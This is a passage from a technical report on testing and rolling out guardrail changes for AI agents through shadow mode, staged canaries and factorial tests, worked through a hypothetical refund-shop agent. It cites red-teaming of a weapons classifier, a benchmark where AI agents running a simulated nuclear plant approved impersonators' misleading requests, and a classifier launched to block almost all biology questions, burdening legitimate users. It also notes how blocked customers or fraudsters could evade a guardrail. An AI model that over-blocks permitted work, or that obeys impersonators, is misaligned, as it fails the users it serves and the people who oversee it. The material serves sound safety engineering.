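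Anthropic has published a much larger example, for a classifier that guards a chat model against requests for help with weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the classifier in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which they compare with 0.38% for an earlier system. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% comes from an older paper. They report that the previous generation flagged 0.073% of production traffic, and that two intermediate designs flagged slightly under 0.04%. The new system's clearer advantages were that it used much less compute and resisted attacks.

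The 0.05% flag rate includes correct blocks, so the classifier would wrongly block at most 0.05% of all queries. The rate doesn't measure missed harms. Cunningham and colleagues tested for those separately by having people spend about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the classifier, which turned up one serious weakness.

Shadow mode cannot show what happens after a block. The agent might find a safer route, as OpenAI's coding agent did after four of seven rejections, or the customer might rephrase the request, phone the shop or leave. Later flags in the same session are unreliable because an enforced block would have changed what followed. The shop should therefore count the sessions with at least one would-be block, not the total number of flags.

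That count can still help the shop work out which change moved the completion rate. Suppose Change A would have blocked 300 more sessions a day, or 1.5% of the total. Even if all of those sessions would otherwise have ended in a completed task, and none recovered after the block, completion would fall by only 1.5 points. The shop could then rule out the earlier possibility that Change A lowers completion by 4 points.

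Shadow mode can measure the harms a loosened guardrail would miss, because the old guardrail still catches them. The shop can log every refund it would have paid automatically under the higher approval limit (Change C), while employees continue to review them. If employees refuse 20 of these refunds as fraudulent in a week, the shop would have paid all 20 under Change C. The log can't show whether more fraudsters would arrive once they learned of the higher limit, or how many honest customers would stay because they no longer had to wait.

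The identity check is the hardest of the three changes to test this way, because it is an instruction to the agent. The shop could generate the new agent's reply to each live message without sending it, but it would never see how the customer would respond to that reply. Similarly, Google says of software in general that test environments never match production exactly, and that some defects appear only when real traffic reaches the new version.

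## Releasing a guardrail change in stages

After testing a change, the refund shop can release it to a few people first to limit the damage from any fault the tests missed. A staged release goes to the team's own staff, then to a canary group (a small share of users), then to a larger share, and finally to everyone. Before the release starts, the team decides how long each stage will last, which results will stop it, who may approve the next stage, and which configuration to restore if something goes wrong.

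Google illustrates the benefit with a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If 5% of traffic goes to that version, only 1% of all requests fail. But a one-point rise across the whole service can look like ordinary noise, so the team has to track the canary and the control separately. It also has to match the metric's time window to the canary's length. If a canary has run for 30 minutes, a count of errors over the past hour will include errors from before the change.

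AWS recommends starting a new version of an agent at 5–10% of traffic. For the refund shop, 5% is 1,000 sessions a day. That is enough to detect a collapse in task completion within hours, but detecting a doubling of fraud would take about 16 days.

### Moving from one stage to the next

A guardrail change usually goes to staff first because they can report faults quickly. OpenAI used Codex's automatic reviewer internally before releasing it to users in April 2026, according to Trębacz and colleagues. OpenAI still tracks how often actions need review, how often the reviewer rejects them, how much delay it adds and how often users override it.

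However, testing on staff gives a poor estimate of error rates, because the refund shop's employees presumably don't commit refund fraud, and they know how to word a request. It can show whether the software works and whether the refusal message makes sense, but not how many honest customers the change will block.

In a small canary, Google prefers the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and leaves subtler metrics to larger stages. At the refund shop, for example, with 1,000 canary sessions a day, chance alone would put completion at least 2 points below the control about one day in eighteen, so a stop threshold of 2 points would halt too many harmless changes. On the first day the shop should use a threshold of about 4 points, because chance would produce a drop that large less than one time in a thousand. After a week, with 7,000 canary sessions, it can lower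 the threshold to 1.5 points with the same small risk of a false alarm.

Google suggests ranking metrics by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, and keeping no more than about a dozen. Every metric needs its own limit, and if the limits trip too often, people start to ignore the canary. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends basing the limits on the agent's current performance and tightening them as its record improves.

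Checking the results every day raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team repeats an ordinary 5% test on the accumulating data each day for ten days, that chance is about 19%. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for controlling releases, uses them to detect a decline and can then roll back the change automatically. It also rolls back a change that too few users have received during a step, so a team can't mistake a lack of data for evidence that the change did no harm.

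If a canary fails, the team should investigate before trying again. If a test catches a harmful change 80% of the time, a team that allows itself three attempts has a 49% chance of passing the change at least once. Retrying can also make an automated check less reliable. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day and learned from past releases what was normal for each service. If someone kept retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the system would eventually treat the fault as normal.

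Software can stop a rollout, but a named person should approve each step forward, because some results will be ambiguous. OpenAI had such a case in April 2025, when expert testers were uneasy about an update that had done well on other tests. The person who proposed the change should not be the only one to judge it, and anyone on the team should be able to stop the rollout.

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Several at once are hard to keep track of, especially during an incident, and the changes can contaminate one another's results. If two changes go to the same 5% of accounts, the team can't separate their effects, just as in a bundled release. Overlapping tests can avoid this, but only by randomising each change separately. LaunchDarkly enforces a narrower rule by blocking a monitored rollout on any setting that already has another rollout or experiment running.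 The refund shop could still release its new classifier threshold and approval limit together if it stored them as separate settings.

### Assigning sessions to the old or new configuration

An agent makes many requests during one task, so a team should never assign each request separately to the old or new configuration. If 5% of requests went to the new one, about 40% of ten-request sessions would use it at least once, and nearly all of those sessions would mix the two configurations. A stricter guardrail would also be easy to evade. If the new threshold blocked a refund request that scored 0.7, the customer could send it again and have a 95% chance of meeting the old threshold.

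Assigning whole sessions prevents the mixing, but a blocked customer can still open another session. The refund shop should therefore assign whole accounts instead. Its software can convert each account number into a fixed, random-looking number from 0 to 99 and give the change to accounts with numbers below 5. If the shop later raises the cut-off to 50, the accounts that already have the change keep it. The shop should reshuffle the numbers for each new change, or the same customers will always get changes first.

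Fraudsters with several accounts can still switch between them. If someone fails with a canary account and succeeds with a control account, fraud falls in the canary and rises in the control, so the comparison overstates the benefit. Putting accounts that share a payment card or address in the same group would reduce this error.

A canary also has to run longer than the longest task. Google recommends that it cover at least one complete unit of work, which for an agent may take hours. A one-hour canary of an agent that often works overnight would count only the tasks that finished quickly, and those may be the easiest. The team should compare sessions that started in the same period and wait until nearly all of them have finished. Each session should normally keep the same configuration throughout. The team also needs to decide beforehand whether a rollback will interrupt sessions already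 running on the new configuration.

Even with careful assignment, the canary can affect the control. In Google's example, a user's first request goes to the canary and the second goes to the control, and the canary's answer may change what the user asks next. Agents can also affect each other through shared memory or files. Suppose a company's agents share notes, and an agent on the new configuration writes that every refund needs an identity check. Agents in the control may read the note and start asking for identification too. The measured difference would shrink, and the team might conclude that the change does very little.

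The remedy is to give each group its own memory and files, or to assign everyone who shares them to the same group. Assigning whole companies to groups leaves far fewer independent units to compare, so the test has to run longer.

People can be a shared resource as well. If Change C (the higher approval limit) sends fewer refunds to the shop's employees, customers in the control group will also wait less, so the comparison will miss part of the benefit. If a change overloads something both groups share, both may get worse and show no difference. Davidovič and Beyer's system checked only whether the canary was worse than the control, not whether the service was healthy. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well. The refund shop could pause the rollout if completion fell below 80% in both groups.

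### Limiting what the agent can do

A 5% canary limits how many sessions a bad change can affect, but not how much harm each session can do. An agent with permission to delete a customer database could do so in a single session. Teams should also stage a release by the severity of the possible harm.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* sets out a ladder for workflows in which agents act on software projects:

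1. In report-only mode, the agent describes what it found.
2. In staged mode, it shows the changes it would make, and people review them.
3. In shadow evaluation, it makes real changes to a safe copy.
4. In production, it makes changes to the live system.

GitHub's "shadow evaluation" differs from what this report calls shadow mode because the agent carries out its actions, though only on the copy. GitHub considers a preview enough when the main risk is that the agent will make a bad decision. A copy is necessary when writing the change could go wrong, for example if two agents edited the same item at once. GitHub also recommends saving each prediction when the agent makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs, and recording who made any later correction. An employee's decision to reverse a refund is better evidence of a mistake than an automatic edit.

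In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They propose that each level of authority should have its own permitted tools, required checks, and rules for rollout and rollback. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems. An agent's success at a lower level of authority is therefore a weak reason to skip checks at a higher one.

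The refund shop could combine both kinds of staging for Change C. It could first raise the approval limit from $100 to $125 for 5% of accounts and cap the newly unreviewed refunds at $1,000 a day. The canary's losses could then not exceed that cap, no matter how many fraudsters discovered the new limit.

### When one group has less protection

Every comparison of two guardrail settings leaves one group with less protection than the other. If the team is tightening a guardrail, that group is the control. Suppose Change A (the lower classifier threshold) would stop 10 fraudulent refunds a day if it applied to everyone. Holding it back from 95% of accounts for a week lets through about 67 fraudulent refunds. If they average $60 each, the comparison costs the shop about $4,000.

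That is acceptable if the shop doesn't know whether the benefit justifies the extra false blocks. The control group has the same protection as before, the period is short, and the shop bears the loss. The case is weaker for Change B (the identity check), which protects customers whose order numbers someone else has obtained. Those customers haven't agreed to take part in a test, and the shop would at least have to compensate any it failed to protect.

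If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, keeping a control group on the old, weaker guardrail is hard to justify. The team can instead release the stricter guardrail to everyone and run the old one in shadow mode. Staff can then label a sample of the logged actions that the old guardrail would have allowed, to estimate how many were harmful. However, this can't show how people would have behaved under the old guardrail.

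When a team loosens a guardrail, a canary exposes live traffic to the new risk. Shadow mode adds no risk, so it should come first. In the earlier example, a week in shadow mode revealed 20 fraudulent refunds. In a 5% canary of Change C, the agent would have paid about one of them. That would have been a small loss, but also very little evidence.

The canary still shows how people respond, which shadow mode can't. But fraud may be lower during the canary than after the full release, because fraudsters might not notice a new limit that applies to one account in twenty. The shop should therefore keep the daily cap on unreviewed refunds for a while after the full release.

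Anthropic released a permission change in stages when it let a classifier replace human approval of individual actions in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the option on 24 March as a preview for Team customers, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. It became available to everyone on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but stayed optional for Enterprise and API customers so that their administrators could review it. Users who had set a different default kept it. In late October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

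These stages limited exposure and gave Anthropic time for tests, including its experiment with paid testers. They were less useful for measuring effects, because users were not assigned to groups at random. Before August, the people using the classifier had chosen to use it, and Enterprise customers may do different work from people on cheaper plans.

A team can also start with a strict guardrail whose mistakes are easy to recover from. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flagged a question, a less capable model, Opus 5, answered it instead, so a false block usually meant a weaker answer rather than a refusal. In August 2026, after retraining the classifier on more detailed rules, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer switches to Opus 5 in its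 tests. It checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but it did not publish a miss rate.

Starting with strict guardrails makes sense when a missed harm could be catastrophic, since a team can correct false blocks later. Until then, those blocks burden legitimate users. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Axios reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions after the next update, in September. That update also brought new models and lower costs, so it was a bundled release.

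The refund shop could also use a reversible option by sending requests that score from 0.6 up to 0.8 to an employee instead of blocking them. Honest customers would wait longer but still get their money, and each of the employee's decisions would give the shop a label for measuring the classifier. The shop would need enough employees to handle the extra work.

### When a fix can't wait

An attack may already be under way by the time a team has a fix ready. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network filters and delivers traffic for many websites, was changing its web firewall in response to a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A team with an urgent change to an AI agent's guardrails also has to choose how fast to release it.

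Cloudflare (2025) explains in its account of the outage that its firewall inspected only the first 128 KB of each request. To protect more customers, the company began raising the limit to 1 MB in stages. Staff then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customer traffic, so they switched it off through a system that sends new settings to every server within seconds.

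Switching off the tool triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. From 08:47 UTC, websites that used an older version of Cloudflare's software with a standard set of firewall rules returned errors. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, but staff did not reverse the change until 09:11, and service returned a minute later. Staff had followed an established procedure for disabling a rule quickly, but the company had never used it on that type of rule. If Cloudflare had first changed the setting on a representative 5% of servers, only about 1.4% of traffic would have failed.

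Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) reports that the staged change, a larger inspection limit, led to a surge in false positives. The company restored the old limits for paying customers but kept the 1 MB limit on its free plans, where false positives had not increased. A canary release to free users alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. Cloudflare normally releases software to employees first and then to free users, which protects paying customers but can hide a fault that affects only them.

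Releasing an urgent fix in stages leaves everyone outside the canary exposed while the team waits. But an urgent fix has usually had less testing than an ordinary change, and if the team skips the stages, a fault in it reaches everyone at once. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), both of the company's large outages that winter followed settings changes it had sent everywhere immediately. The earlier outage, on 18 November, began with an automatic update to a classifier that detects bots. Cloudflare concluded that instant worldwide changes are "rarely necessary" and decided to stage settings in the same way as software, with each team defining its success metrics, its rollout plan and what to do if a step fails.

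Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a software reliability blog, points out that any change can break a system, but engineers can't treat every change the same. They have to judge which ones are risky, and they will sometimes be wrong. It therefore makes sense to stage changes by default, even those that look harmless, and to require a specific reason for skipping it.

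For most emergencies, a shortened rollout is better than none. The refund shop could replay a few hundred past requests through the fix, then give it to 25% of accounts for ten minutes. About 35 sessions would start in that time, and about 29 would normally end in a completed task, so the shop would soon notice if the fix had stopped refunds altogether. It couldn't measure smaller effects, but it could look for those after the attack. A 5% canary would produce only about seven sessions, too few to learn much from.

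The shop could also pause the risky action while it tests the fix, for example by sending every refund to an employee. It should rehearse this beforehand with each kind of refund, since Cloudflare's procedure failed in a situation where nobody had tested it. Staff also need access to the tools for pausing the action. Cloudflare says its security controls slowed its response to both outages by keeping staff from the tools they needed.

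Skipping stages is reasonable if serious harm is already happening and the team can't pause the risky action but can reverse the fix quickly. The team should then freeze all other changes and accept that the fix may be too strict. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a similar compromise, in which Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and said it would refine the classifier later. An emergency release has no control group, so running the old guardrail in shadow mode is the best way to find out which extra blocks came from the fix.

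### A rollout plan for Change A

Suppose a week in shadow mode has shown that Change A would block 60 more requests a day, instead of the 300 in the earlier example. Staff judged 10 of them fraudulent and 50 honest. The classifier would then block 260 requests a day, up from 200. Nobody is exploiting the gap in an unusual way, so the shop can afford a control group. Its sample record went from 5% of sessions to all of them after a week. This more careful plan adds a stage at 50% and assigns accounts instead of sessions:

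| Stage | Who gets the 0.6 threshold | Minimum length | Restore configuration 14 if | Who approves the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employees' accounts, with 50 invented claims | 1 day | The software blocks or passes any claim wrongly for its score, or a blocked employee can't find how to reach a person | Lead engineer |
| Canary | 5% of accounts | 7 days | Completion is 4 points below the control after one day, or 1.5 points below after seven; or there are more than 25 blocks in a day | Head of customer service |
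| Half | 50% of accounts | 7 days | Completion is 1 point below the control after seven days, or there are more than 170 blocks in a day | Head of customer service, after hearing from the fraud team |
| Everyone | All accounts | 14 days | Completion is below 80% for two days running, or there are more than 320 blocks in a day | Head of customer service, who names configuration 15 the new baseline |

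The engineer on duty may stop the rollout at any stage. The head of the fraud team proposed the change, so someone else approves each step. During the rollout, the shop holds back changes B and C and keeps the model version and system prompt fixed.

The limits on blocks come from the shadow-mode forecast of about 13 blocks a day in the canary. Chance alone would produce more than 25 on only about one day in a thousand. The extra blocks can lower completion by at most 0.3 points. If completion in the canary drops by much more than that, the shop should look for another fault, such as an agent that abandons the session after a block instead of directing the customer to a person.

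The shop needs the 50% stage mainly to measure fraud. If Change A stops 10 of the 20 fraudulent refunds the shop now pays each day, fraud will fall from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 sessions. Detecting that drop would take about 17 days with 5% of accounts, but only about five days with 50%. The plan allows seven days to cover every day of the week. The shop will discover some frauds only later, so it should keep the list of which accounts were in each group.

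As in shadow mode, staff can focus on requests that score from 0.6 up to 0.8, this time in both groups. They should also check a sample of lower-scoring requests, in case fraudsters have learned to reword their claims. The 50% stage is expected to block about 175 honest requests in a week. The shop can follow up with those customers to learn how people respond to a block.

The plan takes 15 days to reach everyone, about twice as long as the one week per change assumed earlier. If fraud has not fallen by the end of the 50% stage, the shop should restore configuration 14, even if no metric has crossed its stop threshold. Otherwise it would turn away 50 honest requests a day for no measurable benefit.

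## Testing several changes at the same time

Releasing one change at a time is slow. With 5% of traffic in a canary, the refund shop needs about 16 days to detect a doubling of fraud, so testing its three changes one after another would take about 48 days. The measured effects would also depend on the order of release, and separate tests would not show how the changes affect one another.

Statisticians have long recommended a factorial test instead. The shop would test several changes at once, randomly deciding whether each session gets each change, so that every possible combination appears in some sessions.

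### Fisher's argument for factorial tests

The method comes from agricultural field experiments, which Ronald Fisher's department at Rothamsted, an English research station, was trying to make more precise. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) rejected the common advice to ask Nature one question at a time. He thought Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", because the answer to one question often depends on another.

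Yates (1935) illustrated this in *Complex Experiments* with a crop new to a country. One researcher looks for the best variety while another looks for the best fertiliser. The fertiliser researcher has to pick a variety to grow. If the other researcher announces three years later that a different variety is better, the fertiliser results apply to a variety that nobody will grow. The variety results have the same weakness, because they come from plots with a fertiliser that nobody will recommend. A team that tunes a classifier for one model while another team prepares to replace that model has a similar problem.

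Yates also gave figures from an experiment on peas. Nitrogen raised the yield by 15% on plots without potash, but by only 6% on plots with it. Someone who had tested nitrogen only alongside potash would have concluded that it had little effect. Yates noted that this interaction could have been due to chance, but an experiment on nitrogen alone could not have revealed it.

Later writers made the same case for industry and laboratories. *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments* (Czitrom, 1999) describes a study of how time and temperature affect a material's electrical resistance. Changing one factor at a time took six runs, while a factorial design took four, gave more precise estimates and could measure the interaction between the two. *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (Gunter, 2018) recommends factorial tests to laboratories trying to find out why their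 results differ.

### A two-by-two test of the refund agent

Suppose the shop leaves out the higher approval limit (Change C) and assigns each account at random to one of the four combinations of the other two changes. These are the completion rates, invented for this example:

| | No identity check | Identity check (Change B) |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier threshold | 82% | 81% |
| Lower threshold (Change A) | 80% | 75% |

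Change A alone costs 2 points and Change B alone costs 1, but together they cost 7. The interaction is the part that the separate effects don't explain:

75 − 80 − 81 + 82 = −4 points

In the blocked sessions, this happens because the agent asks customers to confirm their identity, and they type their address, phone number and the last digits of their card into the chat. The software then scores the request again, and the classifier treats several personal details given at once as a sign of a stolen account. An ordinary request's score might rise from 0.5 to 0.7, so it would pass under the old threshold of 0.8 but be blocked under the new one of 0.6.

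Running Change A in shadow mode would not have revealed this, because customers didn't type those details until the shop added the identity check. The shop can now collect the details in a separate form that the classifier doesn't read. If that removes the whole interaction between the two changes, completion with both will be 79%.

### Dividing a joint effect

If the shop had released the two changes in sequence, it would have seen only one of the first two rows in this table:

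| Order of release | Measured effect of A | Measured effect of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| B, then A | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| Average of both orders | −4 | −3 | −7 |

The last change released is assigned the whole interaction, so the fraud team, which owns the classifier, would prefer to release its change first. Averaging each change's effect over both orders splits the interaction equally and removes the advantage of going first. With three changes, there are six possible orders, and the average effects still add up to the total. Game theorists call this way of dividing a joint result the Shapley value.

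The shop should use the four completion rates, rather than the averages, to decide which change to withdraw. If both changes are live, withdrawing A recovers 6 points, compared with its average of 4, and withdrawing B recovers 5, compared with its average of 3. The averages are useful in a report that gives one number for each change.

### How many sessions a factorial test needs

With equal groups, each combination gets 5,000 of the day's 20,000 sessions. To estimate the average effect of Change A, the shop compares the 10,000 sessions that had the lower threshold with the 10,000 that didn't. Half the sessions on each side had the identity check, so the check's effect cancels out. To estimate the average effect of Change B, the shop regroups the same 20,000 sessions by whether they had the identity check. Yates described each plot in such an experiment as "used twice over". Two separate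 A/B tests would need two days of traffic to reach the same precision.

The interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences. Statsig's *Interaction Detection*, a guide from a company that sells experimentation software, calculates its variance by dividing each group's variance by its number of sessions and adding the four results. If N is the total number of sessions and σ² is the variance of a single session, then:

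Variance of an average effect = 2 × σ² ÷ (N/2) = 4σ²/N

Variance of the interaction = 4 × σ² ÷ (N/4) = 16σ²/N

An interaction therefore needs about four times as many sessions as an average effect of the same size. For the refund shop, with the usual 80% power, the totals are roughly:

| Size of the effect | Sessions to detect an average effect | Sessions to detect an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points of completion | 3,000 | 13,000 |
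| 2 points of completion | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 fraudulent refund per 1,000 sessions | 47,000 | 190,000 |

The shop could detect its 4-point interaction in less than a day, although it should still run the test for a full week. Detecting the fraud interaction would take nine or ten days. If the shop wants the effect of Change A without the identity check, instead of the average effect with and without the check, it can use only half the sessions, so it needs twice as many in total.

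A test with too few sessions will often miss a real interaction between two changes. So an interaction that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that one change has the same effect whether or not the other is present, although Statsig's guide says it does.

Equal groups also expose three-quarters of customers to at least one change from the start. The shop could begin more cautiously by assigning 5% of accounts to each of the three changed combinations and leaving 85% on the old configuration. It would then need about two and a half days to detect a 4-point interaction in completion, and about ten days to detect a 2-point one.

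### Using fewer combinations

Three changes have eight combinations and five have 32. The team has to check that each one works before any customer gets it. A fractional design, which the British statistician David Finney introduced in 1945, tests only a chosen part of the full set. The shop could test all three of its changes with four combinations:

| Combination | A: lower threshold | B: identity check | C: higher approval limit |
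|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Each change is present in two combinations and absent from the other two, so the shop can still estimate an average effect for each. With this choice of combinations, the higher approval limit always runs with at least one of the two protections.

However, the shop can no longer separate those averages from the interactions. To estimate the effect of Change A, it compares combinations 2 and 3 with combinations 1 and 4. Changes B and C each appear once on each side, so their own effects cancel, but they appear together only in combination 4. If B and C interact by −4 points, the estimate for Change A will be 2 points too high, and adding more sessions won't correct it.

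Fractional designs are most useful in offline tests, where each extra combination means running the agent through all the test cases again. With seven changes, a team could run eight combinations instead of 128 to find the changes that seem to matter most, then test every combination of those. On live traffic, extra combinations add little running cost, so with only two or three changes it is usually better to test every combination.

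### When one change at a time works better

One-at-a-time testing can do better when the aim is to improve a system rather than explain it, though most textbooks take Fisher's view. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, studied an adaptive version. The engineer starts from a baseline, changes one setting, keeps the change if the result improves, and moves on to the next setting. To compare this with small fractional designs that used the same number of runs, they simulated both on data from 27 published engineering experiments with 66 measured outcomes.

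The table gives the average share of the possible improvement that each method achieved. "Strongest" interactions are those that accounted for at least half of the variation the settings caused. "High noise" means that random error was as large as the settings' effects.

| | One setting at a time | Fractional design |
|---|---|---|
| Weak interactions, no noise | 100% | 99% |
| Weak interactions, high noise | 69% | 75% |
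| Strongest interactions, no noise | 80% | 39% |
| Strongest interactions, high noise | 59% | 35% |

The adaptive method tended to do better than the fractional designs when noise was less than a quarter of the settings' effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of those effects. Frey and colleagues suggest this may be because the engineer always builds on the best combination so far, and so can benefit from interactions without identifying them. With the fractional designs, the engineer can mistake an interaction for the effect of a single setting.

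This is a good argument for changing one thing at a time when a team is tuning a prompt and can do only a few runs. It is weaker when the team wants to know which change moved a metric, because with seven settings and eight runs, the fractional design estimates each effect with a quarter of the variance of one-at-a-time testing. The study also didn't compare the adaptive method with a full factorial test, which for two changes needs only one more combination than the adaptive method.

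Simple comparisons also help people notice mistakes. In *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, Savoie and Frey (2012) asked 54 engineers to improve a design using a model with a planted error they weren't told about. When questioned afterwards, 14 of the 27 who changed one factor at a time identified the error, compared with only one of the 27 who used a fractional design. Savoie and Frey argue that an engineer can predict what one change should do and is surprised when the result is wrong, but can't easily make that prediction when several factors change at once. A two-by-two test keeps much of this advantage, because the team can still compare two groups that differ by a single change.

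### How often online tests interact

Technology companies often run hundreds of A/B tests on the same users, assigning users to each test independently. If the effect of one change commonly depended on which other changes a user received, the companies would often misjudge their changes.

Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* examines four products that each run hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For one day in each product, the company checked whether the effect of one test depended on which group a user was in for another. It did this for every pair of tests and every metric, making hundreds of thousands of comparisons. After correcting for false alarms, it found no interactions in three of the products. In the fourth, about 1 in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric showed an interaction, and none of these interactions turned a clear gain into a clear loss.

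Microsoft acknowledges that it could have missed small interactions, such as a change whose effect is 10% in one group and 11% in another. It also made so many comparisons that, after correcting for their number, it needed very strong evidence to detect any one interaction. The company accepts this because it usually only needs to decide whether to ship a feature. It still separates tests that it expects to conflict. For example, if one test turns an advertisement's text red and another turns its background red, users who get both changes won't be able to read the advertisement.

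Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley, in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, found much more interaction at a major e-commerce company. A large proportion of the tests that ran together had statistically significant interactions, which often made changes look better than they were. Abbasi and colleagues write mainly about researchers who use such tests to measure an effect accurately. A team that wants to know how much of a loss each guardrail caused also needs accurate measurements, so Microsoft's reassurance about decisions to ship only partly applies.

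A team can also estimate joint effects from tests that happened to overlap. In the LinkedIn case described earlier, one test compared five versions of some content on a subscription page, and another compared three page layouts. Of the members who encountered at least one of the tests, 58.5% encountered both. Hosseini divided members into those who encountered both tests, only the content test or only the layout test. The method compares a chosen combination with the old page within each group, then averages the results, weighted by group size.

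Analysed separately, the best content version gained 36.9% and the best layout 26.2%. But the layout's figure was an average over all the content versions that members saw, including some that LinkedIn would never launch. With the old content, the same layout gained 48.6%. The team launched the best combination, the fourth new content version with the second new layout, which gained 96.0%.

Hosseini also presents a simulation in which both separate and sequential testing supposedly choose the worst combination. One change adds 3 points and the other adds 4, but their interaction subtracts 10 points for users who encounter both. Each change reaches 30% of users, and 9% encounter both. The paper puts the gain from launching both at 2.35 points, and from launching only the better one at 4. However, the 2.35 is averaged over everyone whom either change reaches, and the 4 over only the users whom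 the better change reaches. Averaged over all users, each option gains 1.2 points, so sequential testing does no worse than the joint analysis.

The LinkedIn figures may have a similar problem. If the gains of 62.3% and 48.6% from the single changes are also averages over different groups, their sum can't be compared with 96.0% to measure an interaction. The winner would be the same, because counting members a change didn't reach would only lower that change's figure.

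### Guardrails that act on the same requests

Guardrails are more likely to interact than unrelated changes to a website, because they often check the same request. One guardrail may stop a request before it reaches another, as the usage limits did in Maiorano's tests.

This also makes Hosseini's method harder to apply. It assumes that one test doesn't change who encounters the other, and about 4% of LinkedIn's documented analyses failed a check of this assumption. Guardrails that act in sequence will often break it. At the refund shop, the lower threshold blocks some customers before they reach the identity check. If the shop compared only the customers who reached that check, the lower-threshold group would be missing some suspicious requests. The shop should compare all the accounts assigned to each combination, whether or not they reached the identity check.

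The model can also change what a guardrail does. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, had teams of five AI agents run a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sent them misleading messages. An attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function, such as cooling. The researchers switched two protections on and off: a set of ten guardrails, and an AI safety adviser that reviewed the team's decisions. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded when the plant started in normal operation:

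| Protections | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Adviser only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

Each protection alone seemed to help both models. Together they worked better than expected with GPT-5.4-mini and worse than expected with Claude Haiku 4.5. The interactions, calculated as for the refund shop, are −11 and +15 points. But with only 72 sessions for each combination, their margins of error are about 17 and 22 points, so either could be due to chance.

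Across all the conditions, including a simulated accident, the guardrails lowered attack success by 6.9 points with GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Those effects differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the difference is suggestive at best. There is much stronger evidence of a gap between the models when both protections were on, where 1 of 72 attacks succeeded against one model and 31 of 72 against the other. The models faced separately generated attacks, which may explain part of this gap but probably not most of it.

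Lee and colleagues found a likely reason in the logs. The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and the Claude version approved many requests from impersonators that the GPT version opposed. Changing the model therefore also changed the adviser, which was one of the protections. The researchers also suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more of its harmful instructions as ordinary prose, which guardrails designed to read structured actions could miss, but they didn't test this.

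A team that plans to replace its model and tighten a guardrail should therefore run all four combinations of old and new model and old and new guardrail on its offline test cases. If it tests the guardrail only with the old model, the protection it measures may disappear when the model is replaced.

### Choosing between a sequence, overlapping tests and a factorial test

The choice depends mainly on whether every combination is safe to run and whether the changes are likely to interact:

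| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Some combination could cause serious or irreversible harm | Release in sequence, protection first |
| The changes affect different requests or separate parts of the task | Overlapping tests |
| The changes affect the same requests, or one alters what the other receives | Factorial test |

A team shouldn't assign a combination at random if a single session could cause harm that the team can't reverse or compensate for. Suppose a company wants to let its agent delete customer records, with a monitor to stop wrongful deletions. It can compare three groups: the old configuration, the monitor alone, and the monitor with the permission. Comparing the last two shows the permission's effect when the monitor is on, which is the only way the company intends to use it. To measure the interaction, the company also needs a group with the permission but no monitor, and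 it should test that combination on a copy of the database.

Overlapping tests save the most time, but small overlapping canaries are a poor way to test guardrails that act on the same requests. If the refund shop gave each of its three changes to an independently chosen 5% of accounts, it could finish in 16 days instead of 48. But only 50 sessions a day would have both Change A and Change B, or 800 over the whole test, with perhaps one fraudulent refund among them. Using the completion rates in the two-by-two example, the canaries would show losses of about 2.2 points for A and 1.2 for B. The shop would then expect completion to fall by 3.4 points when it released both, but it would actually fall by 7.

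Making changes one at a time is still better when traffic is scarce, when the result of one change determines whether the team makes the next, or when the team's software can't assign changes independently. Google's advice to run one canary at a time also makes sense for a team that would struggle to tell several canaries apart during an incident.

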